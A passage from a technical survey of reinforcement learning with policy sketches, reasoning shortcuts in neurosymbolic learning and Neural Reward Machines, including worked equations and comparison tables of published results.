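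Two tasks are a small sample, and one of them, making an axe, is hardly new. The sketch for getting the gem, which was in the training set, is the sketch for making an axe followed by "use axe", so an agent that has learned to get the gem can make an axe by running the same policy without the last step.

The bed is a better test. Its sketch opens with the two steps for a plank, followed by "get grass", which came only at the start of sketches in training. For the bed, the "get grass" subpolicy has to start at the toolshed with a plank in the inventory. "Use workbench" then follows "get grass", which it never did in training. Andreas and colleagues give only a combined success rate of 77% for the bed and the axe. If the two tasks count equally, the agent must have made the bed at least 54% of the time, even if it always made the axe. So the subpolicies seem to work in new combinations, but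 the success rate for a really new combination could be well below 77%.

Later papers objected that the zero-shot test still requires someone to write the sketch. *Neural Modular Control for Embodied Question Answering* (2018), which trains an agent to answer questions by exploring a house, calls it unrealistic to expect a robot to receive a plan for every question. In *Ask Your Humans* (2020), the agent generates the steps of a new task itself, in ordinary language. The adaptation test partly addresses this objection because the agent works without a sketch, but the agent then needs more training on the new task and a reward for completing it.

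### Mazes and the cliff

The maze experiment comes closest to repeating the crafting result. The agent senses the distance to keys, open doors and closed doors on each side of it, and has to reach a goal room two or three rooms away. The ten tasks use only four symbols, and each symbol appears in at least five tasks. The modular learner again learned faster and reached a higher average reward than the joint and unsupervised learners. Andreas and colleagues show this with learning curves over about three million episodes.

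The cliff experiment tests the method on continuous control. A simulated four-legged robot has to move its joints to walk along a narrow winding path without falling off. The sketches are compass directions, such as "west, north, north". The modular learner again did best, over about 300 million time steps. This is good evidence that the method isn't limited to grids, because the robot has to learn to walk before it can follow any direction.

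The cliff task is weaker evidence that sketches overcome sparse rewards. Andreas and colleagues write that in all their tasks the agent receives a reward only after reaching the final goal, but the cliff task also rewards progress along the path. In addition, four of the 24 paths have one-symbol sketches ("north", "east", "south" and "west"). The reward for completing one of these paths is also a reward for its only subtask, so each of the four subpolicies has a task that trains it directly, much as a subgoal reward would.

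### The missing comparison with subgoal rewards

Andreas and colleagues never directly tested their claim that sketches provide many of the benefits of subgoal rewards, although the experiment would be simple in the crafting world. A few lines of code could check the inventory and give a bonus for each completed step, and the same learner could be trained with and without the bonuses. The claim would look much weaker if the learner with bonuses reached 89% in a tenth of the episodes than if the two learning curves were nearly the same.

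*PLOTS* (Mu, Goel and Brunskill, 2019) later reran the released code for the modular learner in the same world, but on single tasks and with a reward at every step for reproducing a recorded sequence of observations. The paper's own method learned to get the gem in 43 episodes. The modular learner was one of three policy gradient learners tested. The fastest of the three, an imitation method called GAIL, needed 9,892 episodes, so the modular learner did no better even with dense rewards. On a new task, building a raft to reach an island, the paper's method took 92 episodes and GAIL took 20,198.

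Most of this difference comes from the setting. Because the world is deterministic, the method of Mu and colleagues can fix each correct action once it is found, while a policy gradient learner has to raise that action's probability gradually. Training on one task also removes the modular learner's main advantage, which is sharing subpolicies across tasks.

In the experiment, the method of Mu and colleagues took 43 episodes on the gem task with or without the sketch, which has no repeated symbol. The raft's sketch has 16 entries but only nine different symbols. On that task the method took 92 episodes with the sketch, compared with 137 for a version that made no use of repetition. A version that looked for repeated sequences in its own actions took only 80, without any sketch. The learner may not need the designer to point out repetition that is easy to find.

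*Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives its agent what a sketch leaves out, the ability to recognise the materials and workshops in the crafting world, but not the order in which a task requires them. The agent has to work out the order itself, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. Inferring the order was harder for the longer tasks, and the program that does this timed out in five runs for the bed and four for the axe. A sketch would have supplied a workable order for these tasks.

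*Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* comes closest to the missing comparison. Its agent has a separate network for each subtask in the crafting world, as in the modular learner, but each network receives a reward for completing its own subtask. A higher-level policy learns, without a sketch, which network to run for the next five steps. A learning curve in the paper shows that this agent needs far less experience than the sketch learner.

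Besides their rewards, the two agents differ in how they use experience. The sketch learner uses each batch once and then discards it, whereas the other agent stores its experience and learns from it repeatedly. The other agent also relabels its experience, so if it picks up wood while trying to reach the workbench, it stores the episode as a success at getting wood. *Language as an Abstraction for Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning* attributes the advantage to these two techniques.

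Reusing old experience doesn't depend on what the symbols mean, so a sketch learner could probably be redesigned to do it. But relabelling requires a program that can recognise, for example, that the agent has picked up wood. So at least part of the advantage seems to come from grounding, which a sketch leaves out.

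## What fixes the meaning of an unexplained symbol

A sketch learner has no program that recognises wood, so "get wood" can only get its meaning from the tasks that use it. Andreas and colleagues rely on sharing to supply that meaning, and they take the success on new tasks as a sign that the subpolicies found the behaviour their names suggest. Their reasoning has three steps:

1. A symbol that appears in several tasks has a single subpolicy.
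2. That subpolicy has to help earn the reward in all of those tasks.
3. Only the intended behaviour does so, and training therefore converges on it.

The first step is true by construction, although one subpolicy can still contain several behaviours. The network's input includes the inventory, so the subpolicy can act differently when the agent is empty-handed than when it holds iron. The second step is true to the extent that training succeeds. The third step is much more doubtful, and it fails even when there are only two tasks.

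### Planks, sticks and rope

Suppose the agent learns only to make planks ("get wood, use toolshed") and sticks ("get wood, use workbench"). The tree is four moves from the start, so collecting wood takes five actions. Under the intended meaning, "get wood" performs all five and stops, and the next subpolicy walks to its workshop. But "get wood" could also stop at once, or after one to four actions, and leave both workshop subpolicies to finish collecting the wood. The agent would still take the same actions in the same order and earn the same return. Of the six ways to divide the work, only the intended one matches the name "get wood".

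Sharing "get wood" between tasks limits how much it can do, but doesn't require it to do anything. If making planks were the only task, "get wood" could make the whole plank. When making sticks is also a task, it can't, because it has no information about which of the two the agent should make.

Suppose another task, making rope, has the sketch "get grass, use toolshed", and collecting grass also takes five actions. "Use toolshed" then follows two different symbols. If the policies for both symbols stop immediately, the agent is empty-handed when "use toolshed" begins in either task, and that policy has no information about which material to fetch. It could fetch both, but the longer trip would lower the return.

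| "Get wood" | "Get grass" | What the agent holds when "use toolshed" starts | Full return on all three tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collects wood | Collects grass | Wood or grass | Yes (intended) |
| Collects wood | Stops at once | Wood or nothing | Yes |
| Stops at once | Collects grass | Nothing or grass | Yes |
| Stops at once | Stops at once | Nothing in either task | No |

With six stopping points for each symbol, there are 36 combinations. If the inventory is the only clue to the task, the 25 combinations in which neither symbol completes its subtask fail, and the other 11 work. The rope task therefore rules out most of the unintended solutions, but "get wood" can still do nothing as long as "get grass" fetches grass. "Use toolshed" then fetches wood whenever it starts with an empty inventory. More combinations work if the agent's position also reveals the task, for example because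 it is facing a tree.

### The full list of crafting tasks

All ten tasks together don't force "get wood" to mean collecting wood. The agent could stop immediately on "get wood" and collect the wood during a later symbol instead. On "use toolshed" and "use workbench", it would first collect wood if it held nothing, and on "use factory", it would first collect wood if it held only iron. In the ten sketches, one of these three symbols always follows "get wood", and the inventory always shows whether wood is missing. The agent would therefore take the same actions and earn the same return as under the intended meaning in all eight tasks that contain "get wood".

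The same solution works for the bed and the axe, the two tasks that Andreas and colleagues held out, so their zero-shot result doesn't show that "get wood" means getting wood.

Sometimes an unintended meaning even earns a higher return than the intended one. The agent starts "get iron" empty-handed only in the bridge and gold tasks, which both also need wood. If a tree is on the way to the iron, "get iron" can collect both materials in one trip, leaving nothing for "get wood" to do. This route is shorter than fetching the iron first and coming back for the wood, so its discounted return is higher.

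"Use bridge" and "use axe" are even less constrained, since each appears in only one task. "Use bridge" also has to include picking up the gold, and "use axe" has to include collecting the gem, though neither name indicates this. If a designer later wrote "use bridge" in a sketch for fetching grass from the far bank, the agent would probably look for gold first.

The starting points of these two subpolicies are better determined. The bridge and axe tasks end where these subpolicies begin, so the agent must have the bridge or the axe by then. But no task ends after "get wood", so no reward depends on what the agent holds at that point.

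"Get wood" may still collect most of the wood, because it is trained in eight tasks, while the three workshop subpolicies would each have to learn to fetch wood separately. But an untrained "get wood" stops after about five actions, so the workshop subpolicies will often collect the wood early in training and get credit for it. Success rates can't show which subpolicy usually collects the wood, because the return is the same either way. A more direct test would be to run "get wood" by itself and check the inventory when it stops.

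### Reasoning shortcuts

Neurosymbolic learning, which combines neural networks with logical rules, has the same problem. In a typical system, a network translates an image into symbols, and a fixed rule derives an answer from them. Training checks only the answer. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) introduced the term *reasoning shortcut* for an unintended assignment of meanings that still gives the right answers.

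Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, use the example of a self-driving car that must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light makes the car stop at the right times, so no training example counts against it. They also give a formula for the number of assignments that fit the training data:

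N = Σ_α 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data]

Here g is the true combination of symbols in a scene, α is the network's reading of it, and β is the rule that turns symbols into an answer. The bracket equals 1 if the reading always leads to the right answer and 0 otherwise. The intended reading always contributes 1, so any total above 1 means there are shortcuts.

The two symbols for red lights and pedestrians give four kinds of scene. The network must read the empty scene correctly, because only that combination means "go". It can read each of the other three scenes as any of the three combinations that mean "stop", which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings: the intended one and 26 shortcuts. If the rule gave a different answer for each of the four scenes, only the intended reading would fit.

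More data doesn't necessarily help. Marconato and colleagues trained networks to predict whether an odd number of three yes-or-no symbols were true, using data that contained every possible combination. They collected 30 nearly perfect models for each of three methods, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. When they changed the networks so that each symbol depended only on its own part of the input, none learned a shortcut.

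A similar restriction could help a sketch learner. If the subpolicy for "use toolshed" couldn't observe trees, it couldn't fetch wood. But the designer would then have to decide what each subpolicy needs to observe, which would partly explain the symbol's meaning.

The theory doesn't apply exactly to sketches, because a subtask symbol stands for a behaviour rather than something in an image, and no fixed rule calculates the task reward from the symbols. In both cases, though, the training signal depends only on the combined result, and several assignments of meaning can produce the same result.

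### Shortcuts that no data can remove

Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2024), in *Neural Reward Machines*, study a case closer to reinforcement learning. Their agent moves around a grid containing a pickaxe, a gem, a door and lava. It has the reward machine for its task, which specifies which sequences of symbols earn a reward, but it has no labelling function and must learn which symbol belongs to which square. The five symbols represent the four objects and an empty square.

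One task is to visit the pickaxe, the lava and the door in any order. Suppose the agent mistakes the pickaxe for the lava, the lava for the door and the door for the pickaxe. It still counts three different visits and predicts every reward correctly. Umili and colleagues call such a renaming an *unremovable* reasoning shortcut, because it would remain even if the agent saw every possible sequence of observations.

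Each of the five symbols can map to any of the five, so there are 5⁵ = 3,125 possible renamings. Umili and colleagues report how many fit each task, including the intended one. Each total is the number of ways to read the symbols that the task mentions, multiplied by the number of ways to read the rest:

| Task | Symbols in the task | Other symbols | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit A and B in any order | 2 | 27 | 54 |
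| Visit A, B and C in any order | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Visit A, then B | 1 | 27 | 27 |
| Visit A, then B, and C at any time | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Visit A and B in any order, and never C | 2 | 4 | 8 |

The number of surviving renamings can be misleading on its own. "Visit A, then B" has 27, more than "visit A, B and C in any order", but all of them give A and B their correct meanings and differ only in symbols that the task doesn't use. A required order can therefore fix meanings that an unordered list leaves open. A sketch also puts its symbols in order, but the reward doesn't check that order.

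To find the unremovable shortcuts, Umili and colleagues use an algorithm that starts with all 3,125 renamings and tests them on sequences of one symbol. For each sequence, it runs the reward machine on the true symbols and on the renamed ones and compares the rewards. In this example, the machine gives higher rewards as the agent gets closer to finishing. A renaming that turns "gem" into "lava" therefore fails the first test, because visiting the gem makes no progress while visiting the lava does. The algorithm discards any renaming that fails, since lengthening a sequence can't fix a mismatch in its first steps. It then adds one symbol to the sequences and tests the remaining renamings again.

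The sequences could go on growing forever, so the algorithm stops extending a sequence once both runs have reached a state that the machine can never leave, and it doesn't add a symbol that changes the state of neither run. When there is nothing left to extend, the surviving renamings work for sequences of any length. For the task with three objects, this took about one second, compared with 668 seconds for checking every renaming in full. The number of renamings still rises steeply with the number of symbols, and the crafting world's eight symbols would give 8⁸, or about 16.8 million.

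To run this check, a designer needs a machine that specifies the reward for each sequence of symbols, so a sketch alone isn't enough. The designer would first have to write down what each crafting task requires.

Even with such a description, simple checks can miss shortcuts. One check is whether swapping the meanings of two symbols leaves everything consistent. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, prove that when every symbol has a different meaning, the solution can be unique only if every such swap causes an inconsistency, but that this does not guarantee uniqueness. For example, if the only rule for rock, paper and scissors is which one beats which, swapping two of them breaks the rule, but replacing each with the one it beats preserves it.

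A sparse reward may also prevent the agent from learning a symbol's meaning, even when only one meaning fits all possible data. Umili, Argenziano and Capobianco (2026) point out in *DeepDFA* that an agent rewarded only for finishing the three-object task learns nothing about the symbols from a failed episode. From a success, it learns only that the last object was one of the three. Symbols for things to avoid are easier to learn, because the agent is penalized as soon as it touches the object.

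### Reusing a symbol in a new task

Shortcuts do little harm if the designer only wants the training tasks done. An agent whose "get wood" subpolicy does nothing still makes its planks. The shortcut matters when the designer reuses "get wood" elsewhere and expects the agent to get wood.

In the example by Marconato and colleagues, the car's network later guides an ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency. A network that labels pedestrians as red lights lets the ambulance drive at them. Its training answers were all correct, but the new rule depends on telling pedestrians from red lights, which the old rule did not require.

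The corresponding failure in the crafting world is less dramatic. Suppose an agent has learned a "get wood" that does nothing. If the designer wants it to stock up on wood and writes the one-symbol sketch "get wood", the agent stops immediately with nothing. If a new product needs both grass and wood at the toolshed, the sketch is "get grass, get wood, use toolshed". The agent reaches "use toolshed" with grass in its inventory, as it does when making rope, so it probably goes straight to the toolshed without collecting wood. This agent had the same return in training as one that learned the intended meaning, but only the latter has a good chance at the new tasks.

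The names also become an unreliable explanation of what the agent is doing. The active symbol would be "use toolshed" while the agent was still collecting wood.

A meaning that is correct early in training may also change later. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* describes a model that learned good concepts on its first task and lost them on the second, because a shortcut fitted both tasks. A sketch learner that starts with short tasks could have the same problem when it moves to longer ones.

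*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) suggests training several models and comparing their symbols, a test that needs no labelled examples. For a sketch learner, the test would compare what different agents are holding when "get wood" ends. If they earn equal rewards but hold different things, the tasks haven't fixed the symbol's meaning. If they all hold the same thing, that is weaker evidence that the meaning is fixed, since they may all have found the same shortcut.

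### How far more tasks would help

Ten tasks may be too few, since a symbol used in many different tasks has less room for an unintended meaning. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues prove that training on several tasks with the same symbols acts like a logical "and", because an interpretation of the symbols has to fit every task. Adding a task can therefore remove shortcuts but never create new ones.

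They trained three kinds of model to read handwritten digits from the sum of two digits, from their product, or from both. On a scale from 0 to 100 for recognising the digits, the models scored about 0 with sums alone, between 38 and 78 with products alone, and at least 98 with both.

The choice of tasks matters more than their number. In an example from *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a model learns from two sums, 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5. A second task, which asks whether the first digit is larger, rules out some readings, but the model can still read 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, and 3 and 2 as 4 and 1. Asking for the product instead of the comparison would exclude this reading, and Marconato and colleagues write that it leaves only the intended one. But with only these two pairs, the model can still swap 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, since the order of the digits doesn't change their sum or product.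 A third pair, such as 3 and 5, would rule that out.

Adding a task with the single symbol "use toolshed", such as switching on a lamp there, would do more to fix the meaning of "get wood" than adding tasks that take stone, clay and wool to the toolshed. With only the extra materials, "use toolshed" could go straight to the toolshed when the agent held one of them and still fetch wood when it held nothing. In the lamp task, the agent would start empty-handed, and fetching wood first would waste time. "Use toolshed" would then have to go straight to the toolshed, so "get wood" would have to collect the wood for planks. The lamp task still wouldn't settle what "get wood" does when the agent already holds iron, because "use factory" could go on fetching the wood for bridges.

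The most direct remedy is a task whose whole sketch is "get wood", with a reward for having wood. But somebody has to write a program that detects wood, and sketches were supposed to make such subgoal rewards unnecessary. The lamp task avoids this, but it needs its own reward and more training, and the designer has to suspect the shortcut to think of it. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues note that it may not be obvious how to construct a natural task that removes every shortcut. Even when the rules are fully written down, Takemura and colleagues prove that finding the smallest set of additions that leaves only the intended meaning is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

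## Learning the missing grounding

If a designer can't write a program that detects wood, the agent may still be able to learn to detect it. Several methods keep the designer's symbolic plan and train a neural network to recognize what the symbols refer to. These plans contain more information than a sketch. They are usually formulas or state machines, and the reward depends on whether the agent follows them.

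### One network for each part of a formula

In *Encoding formulas as deep networks*, Kuo, Katz and Barbu (2020) trained an agent to follow formulas in linear temporal logic without telling it what the symbols or operators mean. The agent has a small recurrent network, which carries a memory from one time step to the next, for each symbol, such as "gem" or "factory", and for each operator, such as "and" or "eventually". To follow a formula, it links copies of these networks in a tree that mirrors the formula's grammar. For "eventually gem, and always factory", the "and" network is at the top, "eventually" and "always" are below it, and "gem" and "factory" are at the bottom. At every step, the networks exchange information up and down the tree, and the agent takes its action from the top one.

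As in a sketch learner, every task that mentions "gem" uses the same network, and Kuo and colleagues rely on this sharing to separate the meanings. A sketch learner runs one subpolicy at a time, but in their method all the networks run together, so the agent can follow a rule that applies throughout the task, such as staying away from lava, while it looks for the gem.

The training set was also much larger than ten sketches, with thousands to tens of thousands of random formulas of at most ten elements each. Most random formulas are too easy for the agent to learn anything from, so in a test domain where the agent only had to output a string of letters, Kuo and colleagues discarded any formula that more than one string in a million would satisfy. During training, a program checked every action against the formula and gave a reward of 1 for satisfying it, −1 for violating it, and 0.1 for a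 step that agreed with it, or less if the step made no progress. Kuo and colleagues report that the agent often carried out new formulas correctly, including some with up to 20 elements.

In their version of the crafting world, however, they also told the agent how many moves away the required object was. Calculating that distance requires knowing where the object is, so the agent received part of the grounding. Umili and colleagues add that this method doesn't produce a readable mapping from states to symbols and helps only when the agent learns many tasks.

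### Neural Reward Machines

Neural Reward Machines, by Umili and colleagues, are meant to learn a readable mapping even from a single task. As before, the agent knows the state machine for its task but has no labelling function. A network called the *grounder* guesses the symbol for each observation, the machine turns the guesses into predicted rewards, and the errors in these predictions train the grounder. In equations:

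pₜ = g(sₜ)

qₜ = Σᵢ pₜ[i] · (qₜ₋₁ Mᵢ)

rₜ = qₜ R

Here sₜ is the observation at time t, and the grounder g gives pₜ, a probability for each symbol. The vector qₜ holds a probability for each state of the machine. Mᵢ is a table of zeros and ones that records where symbol i takes the machine from each state, and R records the reward for each state. The result, rₜ, is a probability for each possible reward.

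An ordinary reward machine reads one symbol and makes one transition. This one makes every possible transition at once and weights each by the probability of its symbol. A small change in the grounder's output therefore causes a small change in the predicted rewards, which is what gradient-based training needs. The quantity to minimise is the cross-entropy:

L = −Σₜ log rₜ[the reward the agent actually received at time t]

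Suppose the task is "pickaxe, then door", and the machine pays 0 in its starting state, 1 once the agent has visited the pickaxe and 2 once it has finished. The agent steps onto the pickaxe and then onto the door, so the true rewards are 1 and 2. A partly trained grounder might give these probabilities:

| Agent's square | Reads "pickaxe" | Reads "door" | Reads "empty" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pickaxe | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
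| Door | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

The machine begins in its starting state with probability 1, and only the symbol for the pickaxe moves it to the middle state. After one step, it is therefore in either state with probability 0.5. The predicted probability that the reward is 1, its true value, is also 0.5.

At the second step, the machine finishes if it was in the middle state and reads "door", which has probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. The probability that it is in the middle state after this step is also 0.3, because it could have been there already and read something else (0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2) or moved there by reading "pickaxe" (0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1). It is in the starting state with the remaining probability of 0.4. The predicted probability of the true reward, 2, is therefore 0.3, and the total loss is −ln 0.5 − ln 0.3, or about 1.90.

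If training raises the probability of "pickaxe" on the first square from 0.5 to 0.8, the loss falls to about 0.96, even though the reading of the second square hasn't changed. About half of this improvement comes from the second step, because the machine can only finish at the door if it has already recognised the pickaxe. The reward at the door therefore also helps train the grounder to recognise the pickaxe.

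The policy receives qₜ along with the observation, so it can head for the pickaxe first and then the door. Early in training, qₜ is mostly wrong because the grounder starts with random weights. Umili and colleagues updated the policy every five steps and retrained the grounder every 120 episodes on the experience collected so far, over 10,000 episodes.

They compared this agent with two others on eight tasks, half of which included objects to avoid. One had a recurrent network and no description of the task, and the other had an ordinary reward machine with the true labelling function. The agents observed their coordinates in one version of the grid and a 64-by-64-pixel image in the other. The Neural Reward Machine agent earned almost as much reward as the agent with the true grounding, especially when it observed coordinates. The recurrent agent generally did much worse and often settled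 on a poor policy early, particularly when there were objects to avoid.

The grounding problem in these experiments was fairly easy, though. Pannacci and colleagues point out that the objects never moved, so the grounder could succeed by memorising one image for each symbol, without having to recognise a pickaxe in a new place. High returns also don't prove that the symbols have their intended meanings, since some of these tasks allow reasoning shortcuts.

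### Why a reward at the end is a poor teacher

The reward in these experiments rose as the machine got closer to finishing. In *DeepDFA*, Umili and colleagues also tried a sparse reward, which was positive for finishing the task, negative for making it impossible and zero otherwise. All three agents did worse with it. On tasks that only involved visiting objects, the agent with the true grounding had always reached the maximum return of 100 with the denser reward, but with the sparse one it reached about 70 to 80 and then declined. The Neural Reward Machine did worse still, only slightly better than the recurrent agent. On tasks with objects to avoid, both the Neural Reward Machine and the agent with the true grounding learned to avoid the forbidden objects but not to finish the task, and their returns ended up near zero.

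Even the agent with perfect grounding struggled, so part of the problem is that random behaviour rarely completes the task. The rest is that, as described earlier, the grounder learns almost nothing from an episode without a reward. In the pickaxe example, if the agent never reaches the door, a grounder that labels every square as empty still predicts every reward correctly. With the denser reward, the agent receives a 1 as soon as it reaches the pickaxe, which shows that this labelling is wrong even if the agent never finds the door.

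The denser reward doesn't remove every reasoning shortcut. When the task is to visit three objects in any order, the machine has eight states but only four reward levels, one for each number of objects visited. The grounder therefore still can't learn which object is which.

A sketch with a sparse task reward would have the same weakness. Suppose the designer turned "get wood, use toolshed" into a machine with one transition per symbol and a reward of 1 at the end. The grounder could map the starting position to "get wood" and a plank in the inventory to "use toolshed". It would then predict the reward correctly in every episode without learning anything about wood.

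The drawback of denser rewards is that they require more grounding. A reward for reaching the pickaxe is a subgoal reward, which is at the top of the scale of grounding because it depends on a labelling function, even though the agent never sees that function.

A grounder that keeps changing also makes it harder to reuse old experience, because stored episodes contain machine states that an earlier, less accurate grounder produced. Umili and colleagues therefore used a learning method that discards its experience after each update, and left methods that reuse experience to future work. In the crafting world, such reuse was a large advantage for the agent with subgoal rewards.

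*DeepDFA* also tests the approach outside reinforcement learning, on surveillance videos of two people. The machine has three states, for meeting, moving together and neither, and the grounder has to classify what each person is doing, such as walking or standing still. Trained on only eight videos, but with a label for every frame, the system reached an F1 score of 0.85 (1 is perfect), compared with 0.78 for the best network without the machine. This is some evidence that frequent feedback makes the symbolic knowledge useful on real images, although the score only measures how well the system recognised the three situations, so it does not show whether the system identified the individual actions correctly.

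### Many tasks instead of denser rewards

Pannacci and colleagues used a reward that was sparse in the same way as in *DeepDFA*, but found another way to make up for it. They trained on 10,000 formulas at once, each with its own Neural Reward Machine, and used the same grounder for all of them.

This works for much the same reason that extra tasks can fix the meaning of a symbol in a sketch. The same interpretation of the symbols has to fit the rewards of every task. Some formulas can also be very short. If the whole task is to reach an egg, the reward for completing it is effectively a label for "egg".

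At each step, the agent takes the grounder's most likely symbol and removes the part of the formula that this symbol completes, so "egg, then door" becomes "door". Another network encodes the remaining formula and passes the encoding to the policy. Pannacci and colleagues trained this network beforehand in a toy setting where each action produces a symbol, and froze it.

Their main test was a seven-by-seven grid with two copies each of five objects, placed at random in every episode, so memorising one image per symbol was no longer enough. The table gives the average return, where 1 means the agent always succeeded. "Network tree" is the method of Kuo and colleagues. In the rows marked "new", the agent was tested without further training on formulas longer than any it had seen in training.

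| Tasks | Learned grounding | Network tree | True grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit objects: up to 4 sequences of up to 5 steps | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| New: sequences of 15 steps | 1.00 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| New: 12 sequences | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Visit and avoid: up to 2 sequences of up to 3 steps | 0.99 | 0.03 | 0.99 |
| New: sequences of 5 steps | 0.77 | −0.02 | 0.75 |
| New: 3 sequences | 0.96 | −0.01 | 0.96 |

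The agent that had to learn the grounding performed almost as well as the one given the true grounding. Its one clearly weaker result, 0.77, can't be due to bad grounding, because the other agent scored 0.75. Pannacci and colleagues also measured the grounder directly, and its accuracy levelled off within a million steps, or 5% of the training run. The grounder learned faster on tasks with something to avoid, since the agent could then learn from failures as well as successes.

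The network tree was slower even when it succeeded. In the first row of the table, its discounted return was 0.17, compared with 0.49 for the learned grounding. With a discount factor of 0.94, that means finishing in roughly 29 steps instead of 12. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of grounding, because the tasks were much longer than those Kuo and colleagues had used, the reward was sparser, and the tree had no pretrained network for processing formulas.

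The second environment was a flat plane with coloured circles, where the agent moved continuously. On tasks that only involved visiting circles, the learned grounding again did nearly as well as the true one (0.93 compared with 0.98 in the hardest test). When there was also a circle to avoid, every agent failed, including the one with the true grounding. The grounder was still more than 95% accurate on those tasks, so the agent had largely learned what its instructions referred to but could not carry them out.

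Each symbol in these experiments means that the agent is at a certain place, and exactly one symbol applies at a time. The crafting world doesn't fit this pattern, because an agent can hold wood while standing at the toolshed. Pannacci and colleagues note that one can treat each combination as a separate symbol, but eight yes-or-no symbols would then become 2⁸ = 256.

### Learning from labelled recordings

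In Ground-Compose-Reinforce, the agent learns the symbols before starting any task. Li and colleagues train a classifier on the labelled recordings mentioned earlier (5,000 from a small grid and 350 from a simulated robot). The agent can then calculate its own reward for any reward machine built from the same symbols. The grid has five symbols, for three colours and two shapes. The robot has eleven, which record whether each drawer is open, whether the robot has lifted each box, and which box is in which drawer.

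The classifier alone can't help an agent that never comes across a reward, so the agent also uses the recordings to learn how close each state is to making a symbol true. It learns a second estimate for making the symbol false, which gives ten estimates for the grid and 22 for the robot. To judge its progress towards a red triangle, the agent takes the lower of its estimates for "red" and "triangle". For "red or blue", it takes the higher one. It then combines this with the value of the rest of the task:

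V(s, u) ≈ max [V_φ(s) · (r + γ v(u′))]

Here u is the current state of the reward machine, and the maximum is over the transitions out of u. V_φ(s) is the estimate for the condition φ on a transition, r is the reward for that transition, and v(u′) is a rough value for u′, the machine state the transition leads to. The agent receives a shaping reward whenever the total estimate rises.

The estimates can be misleading. An agent between a red circle and a blue triangle is close to something red and close to a triangle, so it will seem close to a red triangle even if the only one is on the other side of the grid. Li and colleagues show that combining estimates with "and" in this way never underestimates the true value and usually overestimates it.

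The grid recordings came from random behaviour. In the robot recordings, a person controlled the robot and handled at most one box each time. The next table compares the best recording for each task with agents trained with and without the shaping reward. The scores are returns calculated from the true labels, which the agents didn't see during training.

| Task | Best recording | Trained agent | Without shaping |
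|---|---|---|---|
| Red, green and blue triangles, in that order | 1 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| The same, as often as possible | 3 | 5.36 | 4.68 |
| All six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| One object of each colour, in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| Robot: hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1,538 | 0 |
| Robot: uncover the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

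The robot also learned to pick up all three boxes in order, which no recording showed. This is a strong result for learning symbols separately and then combining them. Networks that imitated the recordings, or that learned to predict the reward for a whole task, scored near or below zero on every task.

The robot results also show the danger of letting an agent calculate its own reward. When a network predicted the rewards for whole tasks, the agent learned behaviour that earned high predicted rewards but almost no reward under the true labels. Li and colleagues' own classifier avoided this problem on their tasks.

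The method lets the agent learn a new task without outside reward, but it doesn't reduce the amount of practice required. The agent still needed between 2.5 million and 20 million steps of trial and error to learn a task.

### Inferring the plan as well

Two other methods need no plan from the designer. In *Fully Learnable Neural Reward Machines*, Dewidar and Umili (2025) start with random values in both the machine's tables and the grounder, and train both from the rewards. Their agent generally outperformed recurrent networks on the tasks from the original experiments, especially when there were objects to avoid. They had to tell it the correct number of symbols, which was five, but allowing the machine 30 states instead of five made little difference.

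Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, also work without rewards. They infer the machine and the labels from the behaviour of an agent that already knows the task. Suppose an observer watches an agent carry wood to the workshop but can see only which square it is on. If the agent moves from the middle square towards the tree on one visit and towards the workshop on another, something in its past must have changed what it is trying to do, so the two histories must lead to different machine states. A solver collects many such constraints and searches for a machine and labels that satisfy them all.

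Shehab and colleagues prove that histories longer than |S| × u² steps add no information, where |S| is the number of states in the environment and u is the largest number of states the machine may have. For the 25 squares of the small grid and a machine with two states, this is 25 × 2² = 100 steps. There are far too many histories of that length to check, so they also developed a version that queries only selected continuations. The method requires a model of the environment and the probability that the expert chooses each action after any given history. Even then, it may find a different machine that explains the same behaviour.

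Neither method names its symbols. Before a designer can use "symbol 3" in a new task, someone has to work out what it stands for.

### What the designer still has to supply

On the scale of grounding, the methods come out as follows:

| Method | Plan from the designer | Other information | Level of grounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network tree | Thousands of formulas | Rewards for progress, and distances to objects | Subgoal rewards |
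| Neural Reward Machine, one task | One state machine | Rewards for progress | Subgoal rewards |
| Neural Reward Machine, many tasks | 10,000 formulas | Rewards for success and failure | Bare symbols |
| Ground-Compose-Reinforce | A reward machine for each task | Labelled recordings | Labelled examples |
| Fully learnable Neural Reward Machine | None | Rewards, and the number of symbols | No symbols to ground |
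| Inference from behaviour | None | An expert's policy, and a model of the environment | No symbols to ground |

The third row makes the method seem to require less than it does. A designer can write a separate test of success for each task when there are ten sketches, but with 10,000 formulas the only practical way to calculate the rewards is a full labelling function. The environment uses this function throughout training, even though the agent never sees it.

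This arrangement can still be worthwhile when the labelling function is available only during training. For example, a program can look up an egg's location in a simulator, but not in a real kitchen. A robot with a camera could instead use a grounder trained on the simulator's images, if the real images look similar enough. If the designer has no labelling function even during training, labelled recordings are the more realistic choice, because people can label them by hand.

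## Sketches combined with demonstrations

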